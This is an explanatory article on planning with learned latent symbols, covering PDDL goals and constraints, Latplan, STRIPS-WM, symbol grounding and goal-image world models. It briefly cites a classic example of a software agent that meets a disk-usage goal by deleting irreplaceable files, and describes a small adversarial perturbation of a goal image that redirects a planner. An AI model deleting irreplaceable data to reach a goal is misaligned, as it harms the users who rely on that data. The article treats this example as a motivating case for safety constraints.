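# Stating goals and constraints for planners that learn their own unnamed symbols

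## Planning with symbols, and what changes when a machine invents them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, needs a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. For most of the field's history, people wrote these descriptions by hand, using symbols with ordinary names such as "box" and "at". More recently, researchers have built planners that learn their own symbols from images or other raw observations, then use them to search for plans. These planners don't need a person to write the symbolic descriptions, but the symbols they learn have no names, so people have no vocabulary for stating a goal or forbidding something.

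### Planning in named symbols

The usual way of writing a planning problem goes back to a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. Each action has a precondition that must hold before the robot can take it, a list of the facts it makes true, and a list of the facts it makes false. Facts on neither list stay as they were. This convention removed the need for explicit axioms, which an earlier system had required, for everything an action does not change, such as the positions of the boxes when the robot crosses the room.

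Planning researchers still use a slimmed-down version. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, define a STRIPS problem as four things, ⟨P, A, I, G⟩. P is a set of propositions, each true or false. A state is the subset of P that is true at some moment, and the rest of P counts as false. A is the set of actions, and each action a has positive preconditions POS(a), negative preconditions NEG(a), add effects ADD(a) and delete effects DEL(a). An action is possible in state s when s contains everything in POS(a) and nothing in NEG(a), and it leads to the new state

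(s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

The action model consists of the preconditions and effects of all the actions. I is the initial state, which specifies whether each proposition is true or false. G is the goal condition, which the plan's final state must meet. It may be partial, meaning that propositions it does not mention can be true or false in the final state. Planners read such problems in a text format called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

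Take a kitchen with one cup, one stove and one table. Five propositions will do: on(cup, stove), on(cup, table), holding(cup), lit(stove) and full(cup). Each is a named predicate, meaning a true-or-false property with a human word attached. At the start the cup stands on the stove, full of tea, with the burner off, so I = {on(cup, stove), full(cup)}. A robot arm has these actions, where x is either the stove or the table:

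| Action | Possible when | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift(cup, x) | on(cup, x) | holding(cup) | on(cup, x) |
| put-down(cup, x) | holding(cup) | on(cup, x) | holding(cup) |
| light(stove) | lit(stove) is false | lit(stove) | nothing |

A cook wants the cup out of the way and the stove lit. The goal condition is {on(cup, table), lit(stove)}, which is partial because the cook does not care whether the cup still has tea in it. Lifting the cup gives the state {holding(cup), full(cup)}. Putting it on the table gives {on(cup, table), full(cup)}, and lighting the stove gives {on(cup, table), lit(stove), full(cup)}, which contains both goal propositions. No plan with fewer than these three actions reaches the goal.

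### Goals and constraints

The robot could also light the stove first. The plan "light, lift, put down" has the same length and ends in the same state, but it holds a cup of tea over a flame along the way. No goal condition can distinguish the two plans, because a goal condition applies only to the last state. To rule out the bad order, the cook needs a constraint, which is a requirement that must hold at every step.

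Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added constraints of this kind to PDDL. Their operator "always" is true of a plan when its formula is true in every state from the initial one to the last. In PDDL, which writes (on cup table) for on(cup, table), the cook's two wishes are:

```
(:goal (and (on cup table) (lit stove)))
(:constraints (always (not (and (on cup stove) (lit stove)))))
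```

Gerevini and Long had in mind, among other things, safety conditions, which are rules that a plan could physically break but that every valid plan must respect. The feature has stayed somewhat marginal, and the reference site planning.wiki lists its support as medium and its usage as low.

It is less obvious what a constraint should require when it is already violated at the start. Suppose the cup is on a lit burner when the robot arrives. The first state breaks the "always" constraint, so no plan is valid, not even one that takes the cup off the flame. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had proposed a weaker constraint, dont-disturb, under which no action may make a condition false if it was true at the start. This lets the robot take the cup off the flame, but read literally, it also lets the robot put the cup back, since the condition was false to begin with.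 Weld and Etzioni added a second primitive, restore, which allows a plan to make a condition false temporarily if it is true again at the end. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, but the goal takes priority over a restore constraint. One of their motivating examples was a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files.

All of these devices rely on symbols with names that people already understand. Nilsson and Fikes could write the task of pushing a box to place b as a short formula using the predicates BOX and AT, and they only had to add that the predicates "have the obvious interpretation".

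### The same problem without the names

Latplan, a system built by Asai and colleagues, takes pairs of unlabelled images that show the world before and after an action, and produces a PDDL file that an ordinary planner can read. For a sliding puzzle with fifteen tiles, the file declares 200 predicates, z0 to z199, and fewer than 400 actions with names like a1 and a398. Each z is a latent proposition, a true-or-false feature that the system learned for itself and that has no human name. The precondition of a1 is `(and (not (z16)) (z36) ... (not (z194)))`, and its effect is `(and (z60) (not (z87)) ... (not (z125)))`. The goal is `(and (z3) (not (z7)) ... (z199))`. The file is formally complete, and the off-the-shelf planner Fast Downward used it to find an optimal plan of 14 steps.

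A user could type `(always (not (z3)))`, which is a grammatical constraint, and a planner that supports constraints would enforce it, but the user would have no way of knowing what it forbids. Latplan computed the goal in the file from a picture of the finished puzzle, and that goal fixes all 200 values. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a single bit need not correspond to any notion a human has, and they leave partial goals, such as wanting only tiles 0, 1 and 2 in their places, to future work. Researchers cannot check the plans by reading them either. Asai and Muise (2020), in *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors*, turned the plans back into images and checked those, because the learned representation is "not directly verifiable".

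In a kitchen encoded this way, z3 might, with luck, be true exactly when the cup is on the stove. The code could equally represent that fact by giving z3 and z7 different values, or through some combination of forty propositions, or it could fail to record it at all. In the last case, no constraint over the z's can protect the tea.

The reason to put up with this is that it saves labour. A conventional planner needs a human to write a model for each new kind of problem, which the field calls the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Latplan learns the model instead and still uses a standard planner for the search. The planner therefore keeps its usual guarantees, such as finding a shortest plan whenever one exists, but they apply only to the learned states, which may not represent the kitchen accurately.

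### Where the code comes from

The z's come from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder f turns an observation x into a vector z, usually much smaller than x, and its decoder g turns z back into an observation. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖ small over a large set of images. The decoder's only input is z, so z must encode the differences between images, at least those that affect the error. Latplan also pushes every entry of z towards 0 or 1 during training, which allows a planner to treat the entries as propositions.

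The cup can be in three places and can be full or empty, and the burner can be on or off, so the kitchen has twelve possible situations. Four bits would be enough to tell them apart, since 2⁴ = 16. Asai and colleagues allow far more bits than the minimum because the most compact code is hard to find and planning does not require it.

The reconstruction error has no term for cups or stoves. Swapping entries 3 and 7 in both the encoder and the decoder leaves every reconstructed image unchanged. The "3" in z3 is therefore an accident of training, and a second training run on the same photographs may well produce a code in which z3 tracks something else. A user who had worked out what z3 stands for would then have to start again.

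### The symbol grounding problem

Philosophers call a related difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning for the machine itself, when their only meaning seems to be "parasitic" on the heads of the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. Steels, in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), calls a symbol grounded when the machine has a method for deciding which objects it applies to, such as a classifier running on camera data. By that test the robot Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s, but its designers had decided what should count as "pyramid" and "big" and programmed that in. Steels wanted machines that form their own categories.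 He reports robots that form colour categories, make up words like "wabado" for them, and adjust both the categories and the words over many rounds of a guessing game until they understand one another. Whether this answers Harnad is open to dispute, partly because the name covers more than one problem. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses Steels's version alongside two others.

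Latplan's z3 does rather well by Steels's standard, because the encoder supplies the method for tying it to pictures and no human chose the category. But the user faces the reverse of Harnad's difficulty. Harnad worried about symbols that have meaning only in our heads, whereas z3 is tied to pictures but no person knows what it means. The robots in Steels's experiments overcame this problem because a robot failed at the game whenever its partner misunderstood the word. Latplan trains without a partner, so nothing in its training favours a code that anybody else can use.

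### Propositions, actions and objects

Asai and colleagues define a symbol as a name paired with the thing it refers to, and they count at least six kinds of symbol in PDDL. The kinds that matter to someone giving instructions are propositions, actions and objects, and a system may have human names for some of these but not others. Latplan generates its own propositions and actions and has no objects. Other learners start with action names supplied by people and generate only the propositions. Systems that extract action models from written text reuse the words in that text, so this naming problem does not arise.

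Unnamed propositions cause the most trouble, because goals and constraints are formulas over propositions. Unnamed actions are less of a problem. A cook cannot forbid a398 without knowing that it lights the stove, but people mostly want to forbid states of affairs, and the decoder can still show an unnamed plan as a series of pictures. (A real robot would also need somebody to connect a398 to a movement of the arm, which Asai and colleagues leave aside.) Without objects, constraints are also less general. Gerevini and Long can require in one line that no fragile block ever has anything on top of it, however many blocks there are. A purely propositional planner needs a separate formula for each block, and Latplan needs retraining from scratch when somebody adds a block.

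### Two ways for a symbol to be wrong

Once people attach words to learned symbols, an instruction can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a grounding error, in which the encoder assigns the wrong latent state to a real situation. For example, if steam drifts across the camera, the encoder might give a photograph of the cup on the stove the code that normally goes with the cup on the table. The planner then lights the burner, which is correct for the state it received. Asai and colleagues saw a mild form of this in early versions of their encoder, where some propositions flipped randomly between true and false on nearly identical images.

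In a labelling error, the encoder works normally, but a person has attached a word to the wrong set of latent states. Suppose someone looks through a few dozen photographs, sees that z3 is true whenever the cup is on the stove, and labels it "cup on stove". In all of those photographs the cup happened to be on the front burner, which is the only position z3 tracks. A constraint that uses this label to forbid lighting the stove with the cup on it would still allow the stove to be lit with the cup on a back burner. A more stable encoder would not help, since z3 was never unstable. Someone has to notice that the label is wrong and change it.

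With hand-written predicates, the second kind of mistake is rarely a separate problem. People define the predicate first, so any mismatch between it and the world counts as an error in the perception system. A learned code has no meaning fixed in advance, so its output can be "wrong" only in the sense that it departs from the pattern the encoder follows elsewhere.

Researchers have taken four approaches to letting users instruct such a planner. In the first, the user gives the goal as an image instead of in words, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state. In the second, the user gives examples of what to avoid, and the system learns from them which latent states to keep out of. The third leaves the learned code unchanged and attaches human words to it afterwards, so that people can write goals and constraints in those words. The fourth fixes the words before learning starts and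 trains the system to recognise what they name.

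## How a planner learns propositions from images

What these approaches can do depends on where the learned propositions come from. Latplan learns them from images and uses a bit if it helps to reconstruct an image. Other learners get them from actions and keep a proposition if it helps to determine what the robot can do next. This difference affects which facts the code contains and which parts of the finished model a user can read.

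### From image pairs to bits

In the kitchen, one of Latplan's unlabelled before-and-after image pairs might show the cup on the stove and then in the gripper. Another might show the burner off and then on.

Someone still has to produce the pairs. Asai and colleagues wrote programs that draw random transitions from each puzzle, and they collected 5,000 pairs for the simpler puzzles and 20,000 for the visually harder ones. They list the need for uniform sampling as one of Latplan's limitations. A robot in a kitchen can't jump to a random state, and its camera will record some situations far more often than others.

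The encoder computes a real number l for each bit. During training, Latplan turns l into a value z between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. The temperature τ starts at 5 and falls to 0.5. While τ is high, z can take intermediate values, so training can improve the network in small steps. As τ falls, the values move towards 0 or 1. Training an ordinary autoencoder and then rounding the encoder's output would not work, because the decoder would not have been trained on exact zeros and ones. After training, Latplan drops the noise and sets the bit to 1 if l is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

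### From bits to actions

The earliest version of Latplan turned every encoded pair directly into an action. If the code changed from 0011 to 0101, it wrote an action that makes z1 true and z2 false and applies only in state 0011. Lighting the stove with a full cup on the table and lighting it with an empty one there would be two unrelated actions, and a planner could only take steps that appeared in the photographs.

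Later versions of Latplan group the transitions by label. One network takes the codes before and after a transition and picks a single label from a list of up to 6,000. A second network takes the code before and the label, and predicts the code after. The label is the second network's only information about the change, so training tends to give transitions with similar changes the same label. After training, Latplan discards the unused labels.

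These labels need not match what a person would call an action. In LightsOut, a puzzle with a 5×5 grid of lights, pressing a light flips it and its neighbours. A STRIPS action can set a fact to true or to false but can't flip it, so each press needs a separate action for every on-off pattern of the lights it affects. Even if every light has its own bit, the 25 buttons require 512 actions, and Latplan learned 941.

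An unrestricted network can learn effects that depend on the current state in arbitrarily complicated ways. When Asai and colleagues translated one into PDDL, the result was too large for modern planners to process. Their solution is a layer they call Back-to-Logit, which predicts each bit of the next state by addition:

next bit = 1 if m(z) + e > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here m turns the current bit back into a real number, always a higher one for true than for false, and e is a number that depends on the action but not on the state. Suppose m gives −1 for false and +1 for true:

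| e | If the bit was false | If the bit was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 + 3 = 2, so true | 1 + 3 = 4, so true | add effect |
| −3 | −1 − 3 = −4, so false | 1 − 3 = −2, so false | delete effect |
| 0.2 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so false | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so true | no change |

No value of e flips the bit, since −1 + e would have to be positive and 1 + e negative. Each action therefore sets, clears or ignores a given bit, and does the same in every state, as in STRIPS. Latplan finds an action's effects by applying it to a code of all zeros and a code of all ones. The bits that become 1 in the first code are the add effects, and the bits that become 0 in the second are the delete effects.

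In practice m is batch normalisation, a standard neural-network layer. Its slope occasionally turns negative during training, which makes flips possible. Latplan handles flips by splitting the action in two. This usually adds few actions, but in one Sokoban model it increased the number from about 1,100 to more than 47,000.

The encoder and this layer train together, so the need for simple effects also shapes the code. Asai and colleagues illustrate this with a cube whose corners are states and whose edges are moves. If the three bits of each corner's code are its coordinates, every move along a given axis changes the same bit, and six actions cover all the moves. Shuffling the same eight codes among the corners raises the number to 18. A Latplan bit therefore has to help redraw the picture and change in a regular way when an action occurs, but neither requirement makes it correspond to a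 word.

A planner also needs the conditions under which each action is possible. The AMA3+ version of Latplan examined all the states in which an action occurred and recorded as conditions the bits that had the same value every time. This misses conditions that depend on combinations of bits. If three bits are always either 0, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 before the action, no single bit is constant, so the method records no condition on them and the planner may also use the action in the other six cases.

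AMA4+, the most advanced version in the paper, learns preconditions as effects backward in time. A second copy of the Back-to-Logit layer takes the state after an action and predicts the state before it. The burner is always off before light(stove), whatever else is true, so in reverse the action makes lit(stove) false. Its precondition is therefore that lit(stove) is false. The arithmetic is the same as for effects, so preconditions are plain lists of bits that must be true or false, and training pushes the encoder towards a code in which such lists are enough.

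Latplan writes all this to the PDDL file, together with the codes of the start and goal pictures, and Fast Downward searches for a plan. The person has supplied the image pairs, upper limits on the number of bits and labels, and the start and goal pictures. The propositions and actions all remain unnamed.

### Bits that flip

A planner treats two states as the same only if every bit matches, which causes problems when some bits carry no information. Asai and Kajino (2019) named this the symbol stability problem in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. They call a symbol stable if its value stays the same when the observation changes only slightly.

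Suppose the kitchen code has 100 bits and the decoder ignores five of them when it redraws the picture. A single scene, such as an empty cup on the table with the burner off, may then have 32 different codes, and a little camera noise is enough to switch between them. The planner wastes time searching these codes as if they were separate scenes. It may also fail to find a plan. If putting the cup down leads to one code, but the learned action for lighting the stove applies only to another, the planner can't connect the two steps and reports that no plan exists. It can also fail if the goal picture is encoded as a variant that no action produces.

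The fault doesn't show in the reconstructions, because the decoder has learned to give the random bits almost no weight. A smaller code would have fewer of these bits, but one that is too small can't represent the scene, and finding the right size means training the network repeatedly. Asai and Kajino also found that the original Latplan program did not match the standard mathematical model behind it. Its source code used a different loss function, which suppressed some of the randomness, and they concluded that this discrepancy was essential to the system's early success.

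The randomness comes from the training objective. Besides the reconstruction error, the objective includes a penalty for each bit that behaves differently from a default, which statisticians call a prior. If the bit is true with probability q and the default probability is ε, the penalty is

−H(q) + αq − log(1 − ε), with α = log((1 − ε)/ε),

where H(q) is the entropy of the bit, which is highest when q is one half. The usual choice is ε = 0.5. Then α is zero and the penalty is lowest at q = 0.5, so training pushes every idle bit towards a coin toss.

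Asai and colleagues use ε = 0.1 instead, a prior they write as Bernoulli(0.1). This makes α about 2.2 and puts the lowest penalty at q = 0.1, which Latplan treats as false after training. The penalty is about 0.1 for a bit that is always false and about 2.3 for one that is always true, so a bit becomes true only where this improves the images or the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty. Asai and colleagues compare this to the closed-world assumption, the convention that a fact counts as false unless a description states or implies it.

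The change reduced the flipping. When Asai and colleagues added random noise to each test image ten times, the bits varied less with the sparse prior. The network also used fewer bits. In LightsOut, where 25 lights require at least 25 bits, only 35 of the 300 available ever changed across the test images, although a photographic 15-puzzle still used 299 of 300. The idle bits clutter the PDDL file even when they stay false. The average LightsOut action has fewer than three add effects but about 146 delete effects, because Latplan also lists bits as deleted that were never true.

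### How many plans were valid

Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on seven sets of 40 problems, most of them 7 or 14 steps long. They repeated the tests with random noise added to the start and goal images. They wrote a checking program for each puzzle and counted a plan as valid if the program accepted the decoded images. The table gives the number of valid plans for AMA4+ with merge-and-shrink, the search method that produced the most.

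| Problem set (40 each) | Clean, sparse prior (0.1) | Clean, usual prior (0.5) | Noisy, sparse prior (0.1) | Noisy, usual prior (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, four rendered 3D blocks | 33 | 31 | 24 | 27 |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with a swirled image | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle made from a photograph | 32 | 36 | 26 | 30 |
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 39 | 34 | 36 | 34 |
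| The same 8-puzzle with random goals | 33 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 39 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Total (280) | 256 | 248 | 238 | 236 |

These totals are best cases, because Asai and colleagues trained 30 configurations for each puzzle and, for each entry in the table, reported the one that solved the most test problems. The sparse prior's advantage is also small, at eight plans on clean images and two on noisy ones, and it comes mostly from Sokoban. With a different search method, the usual prior was one plan ahead on the noisy images. Two other results are stronger evidence for the sparse prior. With it, the planner less often searched the entire learned state space without finding a plan, as one would expect if fewer scenes had split into disconnected codes. In Sokoban, 97% of its valid plans were the shortest possible, compared with 78% for the usual prior.

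Fast Downward returned 270 plans on the clean images, but only 256 were valid. The other 14, eight of them for the 15-puzzle, were correct according to the PDDL file but wrong in the pictures. AMA3+, the earlier system, found only 213 plans, but all were valid. It solved just one Blocksworld problem and 14 in Sokoban, so its successor's backward-learned preconditions clearly helped there. However, AMA3+ solved all 40 of the 15-puzzles, eight more than its successor.

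The training data covered some of these puzzles rather thoroughly. Blocksworld has 15,000 arrangements and the Sokoban level has 23,363 reachable states, while each data set contained 40,000 images. Asai and colleagues point out that there are many more transitions than states, so Latplan still had to generalise. Latplan did badly even on a version of the Towers of Hanoi with only 256 states, possibly because some features, such as the smallest disk near the top of the picture, rarely appeared in the training images. It also fails if the digits in an 8-puzzle are rotated or shifted.

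### Starting from what actions do

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) starts from a robot's skills instead of its pictures. In this framework, a symbol names a test that picks out a set of low-level states. The useful sets are the states in which a skill can start and the states it can lead to. If the arm can lift a cup from anywhere within reach, one symbol can cover all those positions, and the pattern on the cup gets no symbol. A person supplies the skills, which can keep their ordinary names, but the propositions the robot generates have no such names.

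*Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) uses no observations. Its input is a graph in which each dot is a state and each arrow is an action, labelled only by type. For the kitchen, starting with the cup on the stove and the burner off, the graph has six dots, because the cup can be in three places and the burner can be on or off. The arrows are labelled "lift", "put down" and "light", and the dots have no labels. The method looks for a simple set of predicates, objects and general action descriptions that would generate exactly this graph. It tries different limits on the number of actions, predicates and objects. For each combination, it encodes the search as a large logical formula and runs a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula.

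Bonet and Geffner recovered correct general models of Gripper, Blocksworld and the Towers of Hanoi, each from the graph of one small problem. Unlike Latplan's propositions, their predicates take objects as arguments, so the same model also covers problems with more blocks or disks. But the input graph has to be complete, because the method treats a missing arrow as an impossible action. *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to partial graphs and to noise that makes some states indistinguishable.

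The action types have names, but the predicates and objects don't. A fact that affects no action doesn't change the graph. In the kitchen example, no action fills or empties the cup, so the graph would be the same whether the cup held tea or nothing, and the learner wouldn't need a predicate for tea. Latplan, by contrast, might encode the tea if it changed enough pixels.

Bonet and Geffner's predicates also have no connection to images, so the model can't be applied to a photograph. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) connects predicates to images by having people first choose a small visual vocabulary. A separate vision system would list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as left, below, overlap and smaller. The learner then builds its predicates from these relations using a fixed grammar.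 In Blocksworld, for example, the robot is holding a block if the block overlaps the robot in the picture, and a block has something above it if it is below another block. The learned predicates still have no names, but each is defined in terms that people already understand.

That readability is hard to get from neural networks alone. Occhipinti and colleagues cite Asai's earlier attempt to learn predicates with arguments directly from images, which produced 518,400 actions for a world of three blocks.

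### STRIPS-WM

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) combines the two starting points. It learns from images, as Latplan does, but finds its symbols with a constraint solver, much as Bonet and Geffner do. Ajith and Chamzas follow Konidaris and his co-authors in treating two physical states as one if both allow the same actions, with the same results, and satisfy the same goals.

Each training example is an image, the number of the action the robot took next, and the image that followed. Every number stands for one fixed movement, so picking up the banana from slot 3 and picking it up from slot 4 have different numbers. The system receives no object names, positions or predicates, whereas some other recent systems use vision-language models to propose predicates.

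An encoder compresses each image into five to seven numbers and rounds each number to one of five levels to form a code. The network learns to predict the next image's code from the current code and the action number, without a decoder to reconstruct the image. Another network predicts the action from the two codes, which discourages the encoder from giving every image the same code. Each distinct code becomes a node in a task graph, and each recorded transition becomes an arrow.

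Next, the solver CP-SAT assigns a string of true-or-false predicates to every node and a set of preconditions and effects to every action. It has to satisfy three kinds of requirement:

- Where the data show an action, its preconditions hold.
- The action's effects turn the predicates of one node into those of the next.
- Where a node has recorded actions but a particular action is not among them, at least one of that action's preconditions fails.

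The solver's model must always be consistent with the recorded actions, but it can violate the other two requirements with a penalty. Among the models with the fewest violations, the solver selects those with the fewest effects, and then those with the fewest preconditions. Ajith and Chamzas tried different numbers of predicates and kept the smallest number that gave a compact model within 300 seconds.

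The requirement about unrecorded actions is necessary. Recorded transitions include only actions that succeeded, and an action with no preconditions is consistent with every success. When Ajith and Chamzas removed the requirement, the solver reproduced every transition in their dinner-table data with just two distinct states, and none of the plans worked. Forcing the solver to use at least as many states as there really were helped little.

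The drawback is that the data may lack an action only because the robot never tried it. Gaps can also make plans needlessly long. In one example, the system takes 20 actions to rearrange a table when four would be enough, because the four-action plan passes through an arrangement missing from the data.

In the last stage, a classifier learns to predict the predicates directly from an image. The user provides a start image and a goal image, the classifier converts both into predicates, and a breadth-first search finds the shortest plan in the learned model.

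| | Blocks | Simulated dinner table | Real dinner table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action numbers | 18 | 70 | 64 |
| Recorded transitions | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| True states in the data | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Nodes in the task graph | 16 | 101 | 111 |
| Distinct states after solving | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Predicates | 9 | 35 | 35 |

The models use more predicates than they would need just to tell the states apart, because the predicates must also let each action have the same effects wherever it applies.

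On the photographs of a real table, the encoder produced 111 nodes for 71 arrangements, so some arrangements had more than one code. This is the same fault as Latplan's flipping bits, and the solver repaired it by giving the duplicates identical predicates. The repair improved planning. STRIPS-WM reached the goal in 100% of the real-table test problems with its learned predicates, compared with 93.5% when it searched its own unrepaired task graph. Both figures come from the same system, so the comparison measures only what the symbols add to the graph.

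Ajith and Chamzas checked the plans against a hand-made graph that covers only the part of the task present in the data, so the 100% result doesn't cover arrangements outside that part. On the simulated table, success fell as plans grew longer, even though the learned model reproduced every recorded transition exactly.

Latplan did much worse in the same tests, but Ajith and Chamzas used AMA3, the 2020 version, which lacks the backward-learned preconditions. AMA3's best model merged the 16 block states into 13 and solved 67 of 600 problems. Running CP-SAT on the same 13 states raised the number to 113. Better action descriptions help, but no solver can restore a distinction that the encoder has lost. The low score also fits Asai and colleagues' own results, in which AMA3+ solved one of 40 Blocksworld problems. It is not known how AMA4+ would compare.

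Ajith and Chamzas then had a simulated robot arm carry out the dinner-table plans, taking a new image after each action and replanning when something went wrong. The system could recover from failed grasps and misplaced objects as long as the table ended up in one of the 101 known arrangements. In those arrangements the classifier was 99.7% accurate, even with disturbances to the camera, the friction and the estimated object positions. But when an object landed between two slots, the classifier became unreliable and the system could not recover. The classifier always outputs some combination of the 35 predicates, and no combination stands for "between slots", so a grounding error is unavoidable.

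Since people supply the actions, anyone who knows what the action numbers mean can sometimes work out what a predicate stands for. In the blocks model, only the action place7 makes the predicate b8 true and only pick7 makes it false, so b8 presumably records whether there is a block in the seventh position. Six different actions change b2, which makes it much harder to interpret. The dinner-table models are even harder to interpret. The learned precondition for picking up the mug from slot 1 is that b7, b8, b19, b22 and b31 are all false. No part of this is recognizable as "the mug is in slot 1", so a user who wants the mug there has to show the system a picture of the whole table.

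## Giving the goal as a picture

A user who has no words for a goal can show the planner a photograph of the result instead, as with Latplan and STRIPS-WM. Nobody has to interpret or name a learned symbol such as z3, so labelling errors can't occur and only grounding errors remain.

The approach also suits settings where no person could have written a model. Asai and colleagues want Latplan to handle new and unforeseen situations, such as those a spacecraft might meet while exploring on its own. A picture can also convey goals that are awkward to express in predicates, such as the curve of a rope, which has no standard vocabulary. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, gave a simulated robot arm target images of a rope in a particular arrangement and of loose particles gathered into a square.

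Image goals are also easy to change. Many learned controllers depend on a task-specific reward signal, but *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) notes that a user can switch to a different goal image without training a new reward predictor.

### World models that plan towards an image

Most recent work on image goals uses world models, which consist of a learned encoder and a learned predictor of the next latent state. Their latent states are usually long lists of real numbers instead of bits, but these are also unnamed, so a picture is again the obvious way to set a goal. In an early example, *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues searched a learned latent space for intermediate steps towards a goal image.

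DINO-WM takes its encoder ready-made from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trains only the predictor, using recordings of actions and camera images. To plan, it encodes the current image and the goal image. It then draws many random action sequences, predicts the latent state ẑ_T in which each one ends, and computes the cost

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

where z_g is the encoded goal image. It keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. The procedure is called the cross-entropy method, and most of the systems below use it.

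Zhou and his co-authors tested DINO-WM on four of their simulated tasks, using 50 pairs of start and goal images for each. It reached the goal in 98% of mazes and in 90% of trials on Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation. DreamerV3, an established world model that they trained on the same data without rewards, succeeded in 30% of Push-T trials. DINO-WM's Push-T score fell to 44% when it used one vector for the whole image instead of one for each patch, presumably because a single vector keeps less information about where things are. Its score also fell to 34% when the blocks had shapes that were missing from the training data.

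V-JEPA 2-AC extended the method to real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video encoder and a predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings, with no labels for the task or for success. The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings. The table gives its success rates over 20 trials per task, alongside those of Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

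| Task | Pictures supplied | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 3 | 65% | 10% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing each object than at only grasping it, and the extra images it received for pick-and-place may have helped. Besides the final image, the researchers supplied one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between the three on a fixed schedule. The user therefore had to know the main stages of the solution and provide a picture of each.

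Results in simulation have kept improving. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, report 98% on Push-T and 87% on a single-cube task. *GOLeWM* (2026) reports an average of 92.9% over four tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains larger predictors on data from several kinds of robot, and still scores each plan by how close it comes to the features of a goal image.

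### Where the picture comes from

These benchmarks make goal images easy to obtain. GOLeWM takes them from recorded trajectories, and *Slot-JEPA* (2026) takes them from a scripted run that had already completed the task. A cook who wants the cup on the table and the burner lit may have no such picture, and the most direct way to get one is to do the robot's task by hand and photograph the result. This is less of a problem for a recurring job, such as tidying the same table every evening, because one photograph can be reused for years. But it is a serious problem for the spacecraft, which is exploring places that nobody has photographed.

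Researchers who build these systems largely accept the point. *V-JEPA 2* lists the need for image goals as a limitation and suggests that language may be more natural. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calls goal images impractical to obtain for complex tasks, and adds that an image gives precise guidance near the target but little when the target is many steps away.

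Even with a suitable picture, the encoder must also preserve the details that define the goal. LeWorldModel, a world model that several of the 2026 systems build on, succeeds in 98% of trials on Push-T. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on scenes with several small objects. The objects' positions could not be recovered from its latent states, so the goal image had no useful effect. Adding a training objective that made the encoder retain enough information to identify the robot's last action raised success to 35%.

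An attacker can also cause grounding errors. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, changed each pixel of a goal image by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. People can't see the difference, but LeWorldModel's planner moved the block towards a position the attacker chose. Random noise twice as strong did no harm, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to have this effect. Still, a user can't tell by looking at the picture what goal the planner has received.

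### One board out of 360

A picture of the goal in an 8-puzzle specifies where every tile goes, even if the user cares only about tiles 0, 1 and 2. Asai and colleagues left partial goals, which would specify only some of the tiles, to future work.

A picture shows one board, but the user would accept any of 360 reachable boards. With the blank (tile 0) and tiles 1 and 2 in place, the other six tiles of the 8-puzzle have 6! = 720 arrangements, and sliding moves can reach half of them from any given start. If the three tiles are already correct, the right plan has no moves, yet the planner will rearrange the rest of the board to match the picture. A user could in principle supply all 360 pictures and let the planner stop at any of them, but the same request in a 15-puzzle would take 13!/2 pictures, or about 3.1 billion.

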